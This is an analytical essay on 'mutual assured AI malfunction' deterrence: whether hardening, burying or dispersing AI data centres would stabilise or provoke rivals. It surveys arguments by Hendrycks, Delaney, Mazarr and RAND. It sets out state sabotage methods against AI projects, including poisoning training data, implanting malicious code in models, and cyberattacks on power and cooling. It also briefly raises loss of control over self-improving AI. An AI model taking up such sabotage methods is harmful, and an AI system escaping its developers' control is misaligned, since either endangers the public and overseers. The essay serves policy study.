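# How rivals may read the hardening or dispersal of AI facilities under threats of sabotage

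## How threatened sabotage is meant to deter, and why it needs vulnerable AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the threat is meant to keep every state from making such a bid. The threat works only while an attacker can disable an AI project, and states can make that harder by burying data centres, putting air defences around them, tightening network security or keeping spare capacity elsewhere. Strategists disagree about whether such steps make an attack more or less likely, and the answer depends largely on what a rival concludes from them.

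Suppose a state announces that its main site for training advanced AI is now underground and has working duplicates elsewhere. Until then, its rival believed it could stop the project with a cyberattack or, at worst, a few missiles. The state has disclosed its protected capacity on purpose, rather than having it discovered by the rival's spies. The rival's officials must now decide what the announcement means, and the facts support at least three readings.

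Rivals may decide that sabotage has become pointless, because it would still risk war and the project would keep running at duplicate sites. Owners of protected sites presumably want rivals to reach this conclusion. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base a strategy on a similar idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that a more resilient AI industry can help deter conflict on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work.

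The officials may also decide that their last chance to act is passing. The duplicates may still depend on the same few chip suppliers, or the tunnels may be less complete than the announcement implies, so an attack this month could succeed where one next year would fail. A government that believes it faces such a closing window has a reason to hurry.

Rivals may instead decide that any attack must come sooner and reach much further, hitting every known site together with the power stations and chip supplies behind them. An announcement of hardening or dispersal would then change their war plans even if no attack followed at once. A larger attack would take longer to prepare and would start a bigger war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes one way this could happen. It warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat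 of ballistic strikes alone, "a dangerously unstable situation".

### From fear to sabotage

The case for MAIM starts with the fear of a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that one state could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the main worry is how quickly a state with sole access to superhuman scientists could develop and field one breakthrough after another, rather than any single superweapon. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the examples of AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines and a missile defence good enough to blunt an enemy's retaliation. Promises of peaceful use would not help much, since Russia, as Hendrycks and Khoja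 remark, would take no comfort from American assurances.

A second fear is that the leading state loses control of the AI it builds. This is most likely to happen during an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. In the interview, Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 human researchers that suddenly has 100,000 world-class AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. Nobody could closely supervise that much work. Losing control would endanger the developer's allies as well as its enemies, so even friendly states would have reason to object.

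Waiting looks bad however a rival's project turns out, because its superintelligence threatens everyone else's survival whether the rival keeps control of it or loses control. According to the MAIM argument, each state will therefore try to disable a project it finds threatening before the project matures, and a builder that foresees this should hold back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which surveys possible international arrangements for advanced AI, describes the same mechanism as a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, in which the threat alone could lead countries to police themselves. On that account, the regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it.

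Hendrycks and colleagues arrange acts of sabotage as an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, in which intelligence agencies learn what the rival is building and where. Hendrycks thought American projects would be easy to spy on, because one unpatched flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging service, would expose the internal conversations of several leading laboratories. Next comes covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt training data or quietly degrade a training run, so that the finished model performs poorly and its makers may not know why. The third rung is an overt cyberattack, for instance on a data centre's cooling equipment or a nearby power plant. The fourth is missile strikes and other physical attacks on the data centres, and the top rung is wider hostilities, with threats to things unrelated to AI. Any act on the ladder that is meant to disable a project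 counts as a maiming attack.

The milder forms of sabotage matter most to the proposal. Hendrycks called missile strikes "pretty needless", because disabling the power supply would be enough. He also wanted states to put their data centres far from cities, so that cutting the power would not black out a population. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to apply pressure in steps, so that small acts of sabotage warn a builder how much alarm it is causing before anyone uses missiles.

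Each form of protection blocks a different part of this ladder. Burial stops missiles but not an insider with access to the training data. Strong cybersecurity blocks the quiet methods but leaves the building exposed to missiles. Duplicate sites multiply the targets for every method above espionage. A state that wanted to leave its rival with less destructive options would therefore bury its sites before it secured its networks, an odd order for ordinary security, since theft and hacking are the everyday threats.

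### Denial, punishment and the timing of an attack

Deterrence discourages an act by shaping what the other side expects to follow from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains, such as destroying an invader's cities. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. It is usually the work of a defender, who builds walls or air defences in advance.

MAIM deters mostly by denial. A rival discourages a state from building superintelligence by making the project likely to fail, through sabotage of the equipment or the model. The builder need not suffer any other harm. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", because a state disrupts a project when it perceives an imminent threat, without waiting to be attacked. The builder also doesn't have to know who sabotaged it, since the risk of failure is a deterrent either way. The original paper's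 conclusion, however, refers to a retaliatory response. The upper rungs of the escalation ladder also involve considerable punishment, since a war would harm the builder far more than the loss of its data centres.

Owners can also practise denial by making sabotage likely to fail, through hardening, dispersal or resilience. Hardening means making AI facilities, networks or supplies harder to disable, and dispersal means spreading capacity over many sites so that no single attack stops it. Resilience is the broader ability to keep working or recover after an attack, through protection, spares or repair. A state that buries its training site may see this as defence, and it is, but under MAIM it also takes away a rival's means of stopping a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore count hardening, when it comes with a refusal to negotiate, as evidence of hostile intent. Such hardening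 is a defection in the sense that it breaks the mutual vulnerability MAIM depends on, whether or not a treaty forbids it.

A state attacks preemptively when it thinks an enemy's attack is imminent, and preventively when it wants to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Sabotaging a training run is preventive in this sense, since the run is not an imminent attack, and the abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the phrase "preventive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja nonetheless describe MAIM as preemption and liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which most strategists would call preventive. Their usage follows from their view that sole possession of superintelligence would threaten other states' existence so directly that the bid for it can count as an act of war.

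The distinction between preemptive and preventive attack affects timing as well as moral judgement. A state that fears an imminent strike has to act on its enemy's timetable. A preventive attacker picks its own date and can keep postponing as long as it expects to have another opportunity. News that a rival is hardening its facilities can change that expectation.

### Cities, missiles and data centres

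The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can strike first without suffering devastating retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the AGI race, puts the nuclear logic in a single condition. Let V be what a state would gain from a successful first strike, π the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, D the destruction the striker suffers if it does not, and I a fixed cost of acting. Striking breaks even when

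πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

so a first strike pays only if the gain exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

To illustrate how protection changes this threshold with invented numbers, suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. If a strike has a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, a gain of about 122 is enough to justify it. If the enemy puts its missiles in submarines and silos, cutting that chance to 10%, the gain has to exceed 9,100. Strategists generally thought protecting missiles was stabilising because it made a first strike less attractive to the other side. But if the would-be striker also shields its own cities, reducing the damage from retaliation from 1,000 to 100, the threshold falls to 1,000. A shield over cities thus threatened to remove the other side's deterrent, and the two superpowers eventually limited missile defences by treaty.

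The same condition applies to a state considering a bid for superintelligence. Here V is the value of the prize, π is the chance that the project survives sabotage, D is any harm the builder suffers beyond losing the project, and I is the money spent. Anything that raises π makes the bid more attractive, including burying or duplicating the data centre. An AI data centre under MAIM therefore resembles the city more than the missile, because its exposure restrains its owner and shielding it weakens that restraint.

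The likeness between data centres and cities is loose in several places. The threat to a city was purely a punishment, to be carried out after an attack, while a maiming attack stops the act that provokes it. In that respect the data centre is also a little like a missile silo, because it is the source of the danger, and MAD discouraged strikes on silos. Michael Mazarr, a strategist who has written on AI and stability with colleagues at the research organisation RAND, presses this objection hardest. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, because the Cold War peace came from each side's secure ability to retaliate and not from a standing threat to strike first. He would protect AI infrastructure as strategists protected the missiles, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike. Much of the disagreement over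 hardening is about whether to treat the data centre like the city or like the missile silo.

Under MAD, a state that waited could still retaliate later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner of an AGI race would dominate the loser in every domain, which leaves the loser no second strike. On that assumption, sabotage has to come before the project succeeds or not at all. This deadline, which MAD did not have, makes the closing-window reading persuasive.

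A threat of denial is also rather mild. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), soon after the proposal appeared, a state that halts its programme loses much the same as a state whose programme is wrecked by rivals, since both end up without it. The condition above supports this. With a prize worth 100, a cost of 10 and no further harm, the bid is worth making unless sabotage succeeds more than nine times in ten. With an added punishment worth 100, sabotage deters once it succeeds more than 45% of the time. The threat of denial therefore needs either near-certain sabotage or substantial punishment as well, and hardening weakens it in both cases. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined builder. They argue that states could steer the builder towards less dangerous methods by tying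 the severest threats to an intelligence recursion, and that the cost of protecting the project would reduce its research budget. That is a reasonable defence of a more modest claim than "no state will dare".

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with MAD on seven features that made nuclear retaliation believable: a clear red line, visible attacks, a known attacker, forces that survive a first strike, retaliation that gets through, weapons that stay under control, and a shared understanding of all this. They find that MAIM lacks the red line, the visibility, the known attacker and the shared understanding, and that the other three are uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Their reply removes the need for a known attacker and surviving forces, but not for visibility, which Jason Ross Arnold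 doubts at length in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). It also makes the chance of success matter more, because an attack that fails to stop the project denies the developer nothing. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training run elsewhere.

The risk of nuclear war could also deter states from attacking a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney write that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a state planning to cripple an American project would have to consider that it might start a nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, but doubts that they would do so over AI, partly because China and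 the United States both have nuclear weapons.

### A proposal without a government behind it

Private authors proposed MAIM. Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might get to and did not claim that China was thinking in these terms, though he had just been in Washington explaining the idea to officials. It has never been entirely clear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation, as Wildeford and Delaney complain. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they do not advocate attacks, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group allied with Hendrycks's organisation, has urged policymakers to "put this strategy into action".

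No government appears to have adopted MAIM. Mazarr judges that neither the United States nor China yet seems to think this way: American officials assume that they are ahead, and most reports of Chinese opinion suggest that experts there expect a gradual contest. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists a national AI deterrence strategy among the things the United States lacks. Unlike MAIM, which threatens sabotage, the strategy it recommends would threaten sanctions and diplomatic consequences against anyone who stole American models or attacked American AI infrastructure.

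However, public silence is weak evidence that no secret plans exist. The same agenda predicts that the details of any such strategy will stay largely classified, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres. States may therefore be able to carry out sabotage well before there is any agreed doctrine for its use. A state that then announces an underground site with working duplicates breaks no rule that its rival has published, and the rival has no agreed way to tell whether the site is prudent defence or a bid for dominance.

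## The argument that hardening breaks the arrangement

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate that a state might try to put its AI projects out of reach, and they give two responses that are in tension. They argue that burying a data centre is so slow and expensive that a state in a hurry would not choose it. They also argue that states should agree not to try, because the attempt, or even talk of it, could provoke the attack the builder feared.

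### The case against burying a data centre

They estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and can cost several hundred billion dollars. If an ordinary site took eighteen months, for example, an underground one would take four and a half to seven and a half years. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a leader that waited for its underground sites would probably lose its lead before they were finished. It could keep training models above ground in the meantime, but those sites would remain exposed.

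Cooling and expansion are also harder underground. A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and a buried one has to carry that heat to the surface through pipes and vents, which an attacker can look for. Adding room for more chips means more digging. Saboteurs also have years during construction to reach the contractors and equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about size and heat, and add that a developer that tried to fix all its weaknesses, including its fragile chip supply, would fall behind competitors that did not.

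These arguments from cost might be enough if rivals waited to see whether the site opened, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect them to wait. They think that rumours of hardening alone can spark fear. The slowness of the work helps explain why, since a rival that hears of the tunnelling can guess roughly when it will end and how long it has left to act. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend formal understandings against fortifying AI facilities, much as the superpowers once agreed to limit missile defences.

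Hendrycks and Khoja ask for less. They want states to avoid hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation", which seems to allow guards, fences and ordinary network security. But they also describe how hardening could become grounds for a much more severe response. A state pursues superintelligence whatever the consequences. Its rivals demand transparency, offer to negotiate, and then interfere with the project in growing steps. If the builder ignores this and hardens the project, they write, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't define those steps. Since the milder sabotage has failed by then, the options left on the escalation ladder are mostly missile strikes and wider war.

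How strongly hardening suggests a bid for dominance depends on how often a peaceful builder would also harden its sites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the builder is seeking dominance, and that a builder seeking dominance would harden its sites nine times in ten. If a peaceful builder would do so only one time in ten, hardening should raise the rival's estimate to about 69%. If a peaceful builder would do so six times in ten, the estimate should rise only to about 27%. The sequence above looks more like the second case, because a builder whose data centres have already been attacked has an obvious, innocent reason to protect them. Refusing to negotiate is better evidence of hostility than hardening, because a peaceful builder loses less by talking than one seeking dominance.

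In the same essay, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nation with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A builder that both buried its sites and secured its networks would take away both hopes. Even if Russian officials believed the builder's assurances about its present aims, they could still conclude that they would soon have no way to check a future government with different aims.

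### When only the missiles are left

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep advanced models and chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, partly through good information security. But they oppose making that security strong enough to stop a superpower, which they say would raise the risk of escalation.

One reason hardening might break the arrangement is that the quieter forms of sabotage all pass through a project's networks or its staff. Another is that espionage can calm a government as well as alarm it, and spies who cannot get in cannot report that a feared project is ordinary. Hardening also prevents theft. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney points out that a lagging state may see no need to attack if it can keep stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because no large gap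 would open. He adds that China might not stay competitive even with stolen models, because it has fewer chips to run them on. A defender of the proposal, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, called theft arguably a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between states. On that view, keeping a superpower out of the network removes one of the least violent ways of restoring the balance.

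*Against racing to AGI* bases its argument about partial hardening on the premise that security will probably improve even if nobody intends to challenge MAIM. Governments may back the largest AI projects and insist on higher security standards. Developers may use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in their own software, and AI-assisted surveillance may make insiders easier to catch. If security improves enough, only the threat of missiles is left.

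A mistake would then be very dangerous. In the paper's example, a state has begun hiding its most advanced work, and its opponent wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the most capable system so far. To keep its threat believable, the opponent considers firing missiles at the building, which would risk nuclear war. The danger is greater in China's case because, according to Delaney's notes, it apparently cannot strike American territory with long-range missiles that Washington would know were not nuclear. He thinks this would make China especially reluctant to use them. That reluctance lowers the risk somewhat, but the main physical option left to a shut-out China could still look, for half an hour, like the start of a nuclear attack.

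A builder could upset the arrangement even with mediocre security. Its networks might keep out a state with modest hacking skills but not a stronger one, and the weaker state would then see few ways to protect itself short of violence. Or hackers might get in everywhere but do too little damage to stop the one project that matters. *Against racing to AGI* treats either condition as enough to make deterrence unstable.

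The paper's evidence for the second condition is a problem for MAIM as well as for hardening. Rather few cyberattacks have had a very large effect, even in active wars involving the leading cyber powers. If well-aimed, crippling attacks are already difficult, then the lower rungs of the escalation ladder are weak today even without hardening, and a ban on strong security would preserve less than it seems to.

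Delaney is more confident that a determined China could sabotage American projects "somewhat effectively" without nuclear weapons. Malicious code planted during training could leave the United States unable to trust its own models for sensitive military work. China might get part of this effect just by claiming to have planted such code. An ordinary firewall would do little to counter that claim, so the developer would need a way to show that its model was clean.

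He also lists harsher methods that neither firewalls nor tunnels would stop. A rival could assassinate leading researchers, or detonate a nuclear weapon high above the country, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would damage power grids and electronics across a wide area and might set AI development back by years. Delaney doubts that the United States could intercept every warhead in time, and even a buried data centre needs electricity and replacement parts. On this account, hardening removes the narrow methods first and leaves the broad ones. He also thinks that the likelihood of China using a method falls steeply with its severity. Losing the mild options could therefore lead to a wider attack or to none, and the case against hardening rests on the assumption that the danger of a wider attack outweighs the chance of no attack.

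### Delaney's fork

Delaney treats the choice to harden as something that follows from a larger decision. Taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, he breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and gives each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
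- China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a 25% chance that threats and acts of sabotage slow AI development in the way Hendrycks and colleagues expect. The probabilities are one analyst's judgements, and he presents them as such.

Hardening bears most directly on the claim that the United States would back down. One reason Delaney doubts this claim is that American developers could continue in hardened underground data centres or through distributed training, in which one model is trained across many separate sites. If, for illustration, such protection cut the probability that the United States backs down from 60% to 30%, the overall chance would fall to about 13%. It would probably fall further, because a well-protected programme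 is also harder to delay by six months and China may be less willing to attack if it expects the United States to carry on.

His advice depends on whether people want MAIM to work. Those who do should have data centres built in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure. They should also not pursue what he calls cybersecurity level 5, the highest of five levels, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Without that level of security, rivals can see the project better and their cyberattacks are more effective, so they have less need of missiles. Those who would rather see the United States race should harden data centres in advance and invest in distributed training, in case AI development has to go underground. They should also commit the country to severe retaliation against sabotage.

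This is clearer than the original proposal because it recognises that the same tunnel can support one sensible plan and undermine another. Delaney does not choose between the plans. He says the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, the odds of making superintelligence safe with or without extra time, and the value of a future shared with China. Mixing the two lists could be worse than following either. A country that secured its networks completely but left its data centres in the open would be following the racers' advice about hackers and the MAIM advice about missiles, and would end up in the situation that *Against racing to AGI* describes as dangerously unstable.

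Such a mixture could arise without anyone choosing it. Delaney notes that private companies make many of the key American decisions about AI, and that treating the country as one actor is a simplification. One company might aim for the highest security level to protect its trade secrets, and another might put its servers wherever power is cheap. Officials in Beijing who read these as one government's decisions could see a strategy in them.

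The racers' list also includes steps to convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it. One possibility Delaney considers is a rule that American AI models must never help to overthrow a foreign government and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. An earlier version of the racing strategy, which Wildeford and Delaney set out without endorsing, would deliberately make it hard for an enemy to understand the state of American AI or to judge where to strike. That secrecy would undo much of the reassurance. A rival will react very differently to a state that hardens while trying to earn its trust than to one that hardens while trying to hide the state of its AI.

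### A ban on something nobody can afford

The two halves of the original argument are in tension. If burying a data centre is so ruinously slow that no state in a race will do it, a formal understanding against it forbids very little. But if some state might do it anyway, the vulnerability on which MAIM rests depends on states choosing to remain vulnerable, and cannot be taken for granted.

There are partial answers. Several hundred billion dollars may be too much for a company that wants to launch a product next year but acceptable to a government that thinks its survival is at stake. An understanding could also calm rivals by giving them a reason to disbelieve rumours. The high cost is specific to burial. Air defences, stockpiles of spare chips and training spread over existing sites would all make a project harder to stop, and a state could adopt any of them without building underground.

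The deterrent may also fade with time, even if nobody fortifies anything. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in distributed computing will at some point make very large data centres unnecessary for advancing AI. The commenter who defended the proposal accepted that such changes were possible and wanted states to preserve their mutual vulnerability anyway, for instance by agreeing to keep their computing power centralised when they no longer had to. This asks much more of states than the small sacrifice of giving up expensive and doubtful protection. They would have to give up cheap and effective protection and deliberately stay exposed, year after year, relying on a rival's promise to do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja lower the stakes somewhat by needing MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can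 verify.

MAIM's proponents also count it as a benefit that hardening drains the builder's research budget. Yet a few sentences later they cite the same hardening as helping to confirm the builder's hostility. The threat gives the builder its best reason to harden, and its rivals then treat the hardening as proof that the threat was justified.

A builder can escape this trap by opening its projects to inspection and negotiating, which is presumably what Hendrycks and Khoja intend. This works only if the rivals' offer is real and they open their own projects to inspection too. A state that refused inspectors because its rival would admit none would look to outsiders like a state with something to hide.

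### Breaking a rule that nobody accepted

In the legal sense, a state cannot defect from an arrangement it never joined. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, so a state that hardens its facilities may have no text to violate. Under present norms, the blame would fall on a rival that attacked those facilities. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable.

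Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that once officials grasp what superintelligence could do, it will not be hard to justify sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance. They may well be right about how opinion will move. But their reply does not cover the period before everybody understands what burying a data centre means, when a state can do it without breaking any rule it knows of.

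Chinese officials who lose the ability to stop an American project have reason for alarm whether or not Washington ever agreed that they should have that ability. But a rival needs a shared rule to infer the builder's motive from hardening. If a builder knows that others will take hardening as a bid for dominance and hardens anyway, it has revealed something about its priorities, whereas a builder that has never heard of MAIM may simply want to protect its facilities. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that MAIM works only if the main states already believe in it, and that, as in nuclear security, there is always someone "who doesn't get the word".

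Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that early acts of sabotage can serve as the warning. An overt cyberattack might do so, but covert sabotage often would not, since its advantage is that the victim may blame bad luck or faulty code. MAIM may not need a known attacker to deter, but a developer that cannot tell a Chinese warning from a criminal break-in has no reason to open negotiations with China and good reason to tighten its security. China, knowing what it did and why, would then interpret the tighter security as defiance.

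### Thieves, terrorists and rival states

The proposal asks builders to protect facilities against criminals and terrorists while leaving a superpower some means of sabotage. A rival has to judge from outside which of these threats the defences are meant to stop. Burying a hall under a hundred metres of rock gives more protection than is needed against most thieves or terrorists, so it suggests that the builder fears a state. Air defences are more ambiguous, because a battery that can stop cheap drones may not be meant to stop missiles.

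Network security is the hardest to interpret. Criminal gangs and intelligence agencies exploit many of the same software flaws, so a developer that fixes a flaw shuts out both. A developer could aim for level 3 or 4 on the five-step scale and announce that it was stopping there, but a foreign intelligence service learns a target's level mainly by trying to get in, and a failed attempt does not show whether the target meant to exclude it. The agency also fails to get the internal documents that might have settled the question. Jason Ross Arnold's doubts in AI Frontiers about how well states can observe one another's progress therefore apply even more to a project with good security. If AI hacking tools give criminal gangs skills that only governments used to have, a developer will also be unable to keep gangs out while leaving itself open to a superpower.

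Inspection could replace some espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja mention methods for verifying the location of AI chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, which could let a rival see inside without creating an opening for theft. But they want rival projects to be vulnerable as well as visible, and inspection provides only visibility. If inspectors saw an intelligence recursion begin at a site their government could not sabotage, they would have no mild response to recommend.

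A builder might get round this by protecting a data centre's contents while leaving its operation exposed. It could secure its networks against everyone, so that nobody could steal or corrupt the models, and still draw its electricity over open power lines in a remote area. If hacking failed, a rival could cut the lines, the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks prefers to missiles, instead of bombing the site, though this would still be an overt attack on another country's soil. But operators fit data centres with batteries and backup generators to keep them running through power cuts, and a rival would have to decide whether a larger set of generators was meant to guard against bad weather or sabotage.

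## The argument that resilience makes attack pointless and rivals safer

Frelinger and Mueller, two RAND researchers, want the United States to make its AI industry hard to knock out, and they expect this to make a war over AI less likely. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, a larger set of generators would be welcome whatever its owner intended. They attribute much of the danger to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that holds this belief may race recklessly or attack a rival even if the belief is false. MAIM accepts something close to this belief and bases a threat on it, whereas Rideout is meant to give governments fewer reasons to act on it.

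### What Rideout would protect

One half of the strategy makes the American "AI ecosystem" more resilient. The other half develops ways to counter the military capabilities an adversary might gain from AI, so that it is not tempted to attack with a new weapon. An anonymous blogger's review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists hardening, redundancy, dispersal and the protection of key people among the measures. It also describes two proposed bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for destabilising uses. Both halves deter by denial, since an enemy that bombs a data centre finds the work continuing elsewhere, and one that fields an AI weapon soon faces American countermeasures.

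The name comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack meant having forces robust enough that leaders did not have to respond to a launch at once. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Mueller said that he and Frelinger were thinking of a slower change during the Cold War. In the 1950s, governments feared a surprise attack that would disarm them. By the late 1960s, both superpowers had arsenals that could survive a first strike, which gave leaders more options and made crises less intense. Frelinger, who began his RAND career as a nuclear analyst, added that the system became more forgiving of errors and misunderstandings, and he called time "an asset."

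In the case of AI, this argument gives a reason for protection that MAIM's proponents leave out. A government that expects sabotage any day has a motive to finish its project quickly, before the attack comes. Mazarr points out that MAIM rewards this haste, because a state that reaches superintelligence before it is hit can then prevent the other side from attacking. A government that expects its project to survive can test a model for longer or pause during a crisis. Its rivals would benefit from that patience too, especially if they fear that it will lose control of what it builds.

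The Cold War comparison is weaker for the rival than for the owner. A Soviet leader who could no longer destroy American missiles could still expect the United States to use them mainly if he attacked, whereas a Chinese leader who can no longer stop an American AI project may face more capable AI every few months. *Analytical Evaluation Report*, an unsigned review posted on a blog, similarly objects that nuclear weapons do not improve themselves, and that if AI does, a country that rides out the transition may only postpone its irrelevance. Frelinger answers in the podcast that the transition will probably be uneven across fields and much longer than some people imagine. In that case, a country that falls behind in one field has time to respond.

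The danger of the period before resilience also depends on how long the transition takes. The superpowers needed roughly a decade to make their arsenals survivable, and fears of surprise attack were worst early in that decade. If AGI is fifteen years away, the United States has time to disperse its AI industry. With only three years, it could reach AGI with its protection half built and a rival that knows when the rest will be finished. A defender of MAIM, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that a state could threaten to maim any project that tried to build a large underground data centre. Such a threat would come when the site was most exposed.

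Some measures leave a rival almost no time to attack before they take effect. A developer can copy its model weights to a distant site within days, whereas new power stations and chip factories take years to build. A resilience programme that put the quick measures first would give a rival less opportunity to attack before the defences were ready than one that began with visible construction. The quick measures protect less, though, because copied weights are of little use without enough chips to run or improve the model.

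Frelinger and Mueller take a rival's alarm seriously because misperception is central to their account of the danger. Frelinger said in the podcast that self-induced fears about AGI could make either country misread the other. *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues that they still assume Beijing will see hardening as defensive, when Beijing could instead see it as preparation for a technological monopoly or a sign that Washington expects a confrontation. The report cites no Chinese officials or documents, so this is only a possibility. But anyone who thinks mistaken beliefs drive the race has to accept that protecting facilities could create more of them.

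The same review finds the strategy inconsistent about intelligence. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a state can tell when a rival is about to reach AGI, yet they want a new centre to spot dangerous military uses of AI in time to counter them. These positions may be less contradictory than the reviewer thinks, because a new weapon has to be built, tested and delivered to troops, and each step can leave traces that a training run does not.

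### Mazarr's plan for restraint

Mazarr asks for more than protection. His proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

- The United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and back the commitment with transparency and other reassurance.
- The United States learns as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, including signs of misuse or loss of control.
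- It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- It makes its AI industry, and society in general, resilient to attack and accident.

The last part is central. For the AI industry, it means hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening facilities, and keeping spare capacity. For society, it includes much stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, public training and preparing to run essential services in a degraded state. Mazarr includes these wider measures because he expects the transition to bring a long series of separate dangers, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system that causes harm on its own. Sabotaging a rival's data centres would remedy few of these dangers.

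The commitment not to attack is the reverse of MAIM. Mazarr doesn't think promises alone would work, because the two countries trust each other too little. He would add cooperation against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He also wants the United States to show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities, so that other countries do not conclude that it means to subjugate them. Such restraint addresses a rival's worry more directly than any promise about data centres, since China fears that an American superintelligence would be used against it.

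Mazarr also wants to preserve the ability to retaliate against an attacker with a wide range of tools. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article calls a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilising. Unlike physical hardening, such a threat takes effect as soon as a government announces it, so the rival has no construction period in which to strike. But it deters only if the rival believes that the government would risk a wider war over a damaged data centre.

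Mazarr's confidence that rivals would stay calm depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. On this forecast, scientific discoveries would still need validating and goods would still need manufacturing, so an advantage in AI would take years to become an advantage in power, and a lagging state would face no month in which it must act or submit. He concedes that a single sharp threshold would change the picture, though he thinks his plan has "shock absorbers" for such a moment. Hendrycks and Khoja expect something much more like a threshold. They argue that a state that started an intelligence recursion could leap far ahead of a rival that had been only months behind, and they note that most leading AI companies are planning for such a recursion.

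### Whether both sides need protection

Pledges of restraint are hard to trust when each side can gain by breaking them. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Resilience could change this by making sabotage not worth attempting.

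Suppose, with invented numbers, that an undisturbed AI programme is worth 10 to the country that owns it. Sabotaging the other country's programme uses resources worth 2 and does the victim 7 of damage, and the saboteur values its rival's setback at 4. Each country then gains 2 by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both do it and each ends up with 5. Now suppose that protection on both sides reduces the effect of an attack by three quarters. The setback is then worth only 1 to the saboteur, but the attack still uses 2, so neither attacks and both keep 10. In this example, protection makes it in each country's interest to keep a promise not to attack.

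If only the United States protects its sites, China stops attacking because attacks would leave it worse off, but the United States still gains from sabotaging China. The payoffs are then 12 for the United States and 3 for China, which is worse for China than the mutual sabotage it started with. A Chinese government that foresaw this would have a reason to stop the United States from finishing its protection, or to protect its own sites at the same pace. An American commitment not to attack might reassure China, if China believed it, because China would then keep its payoff of 10.

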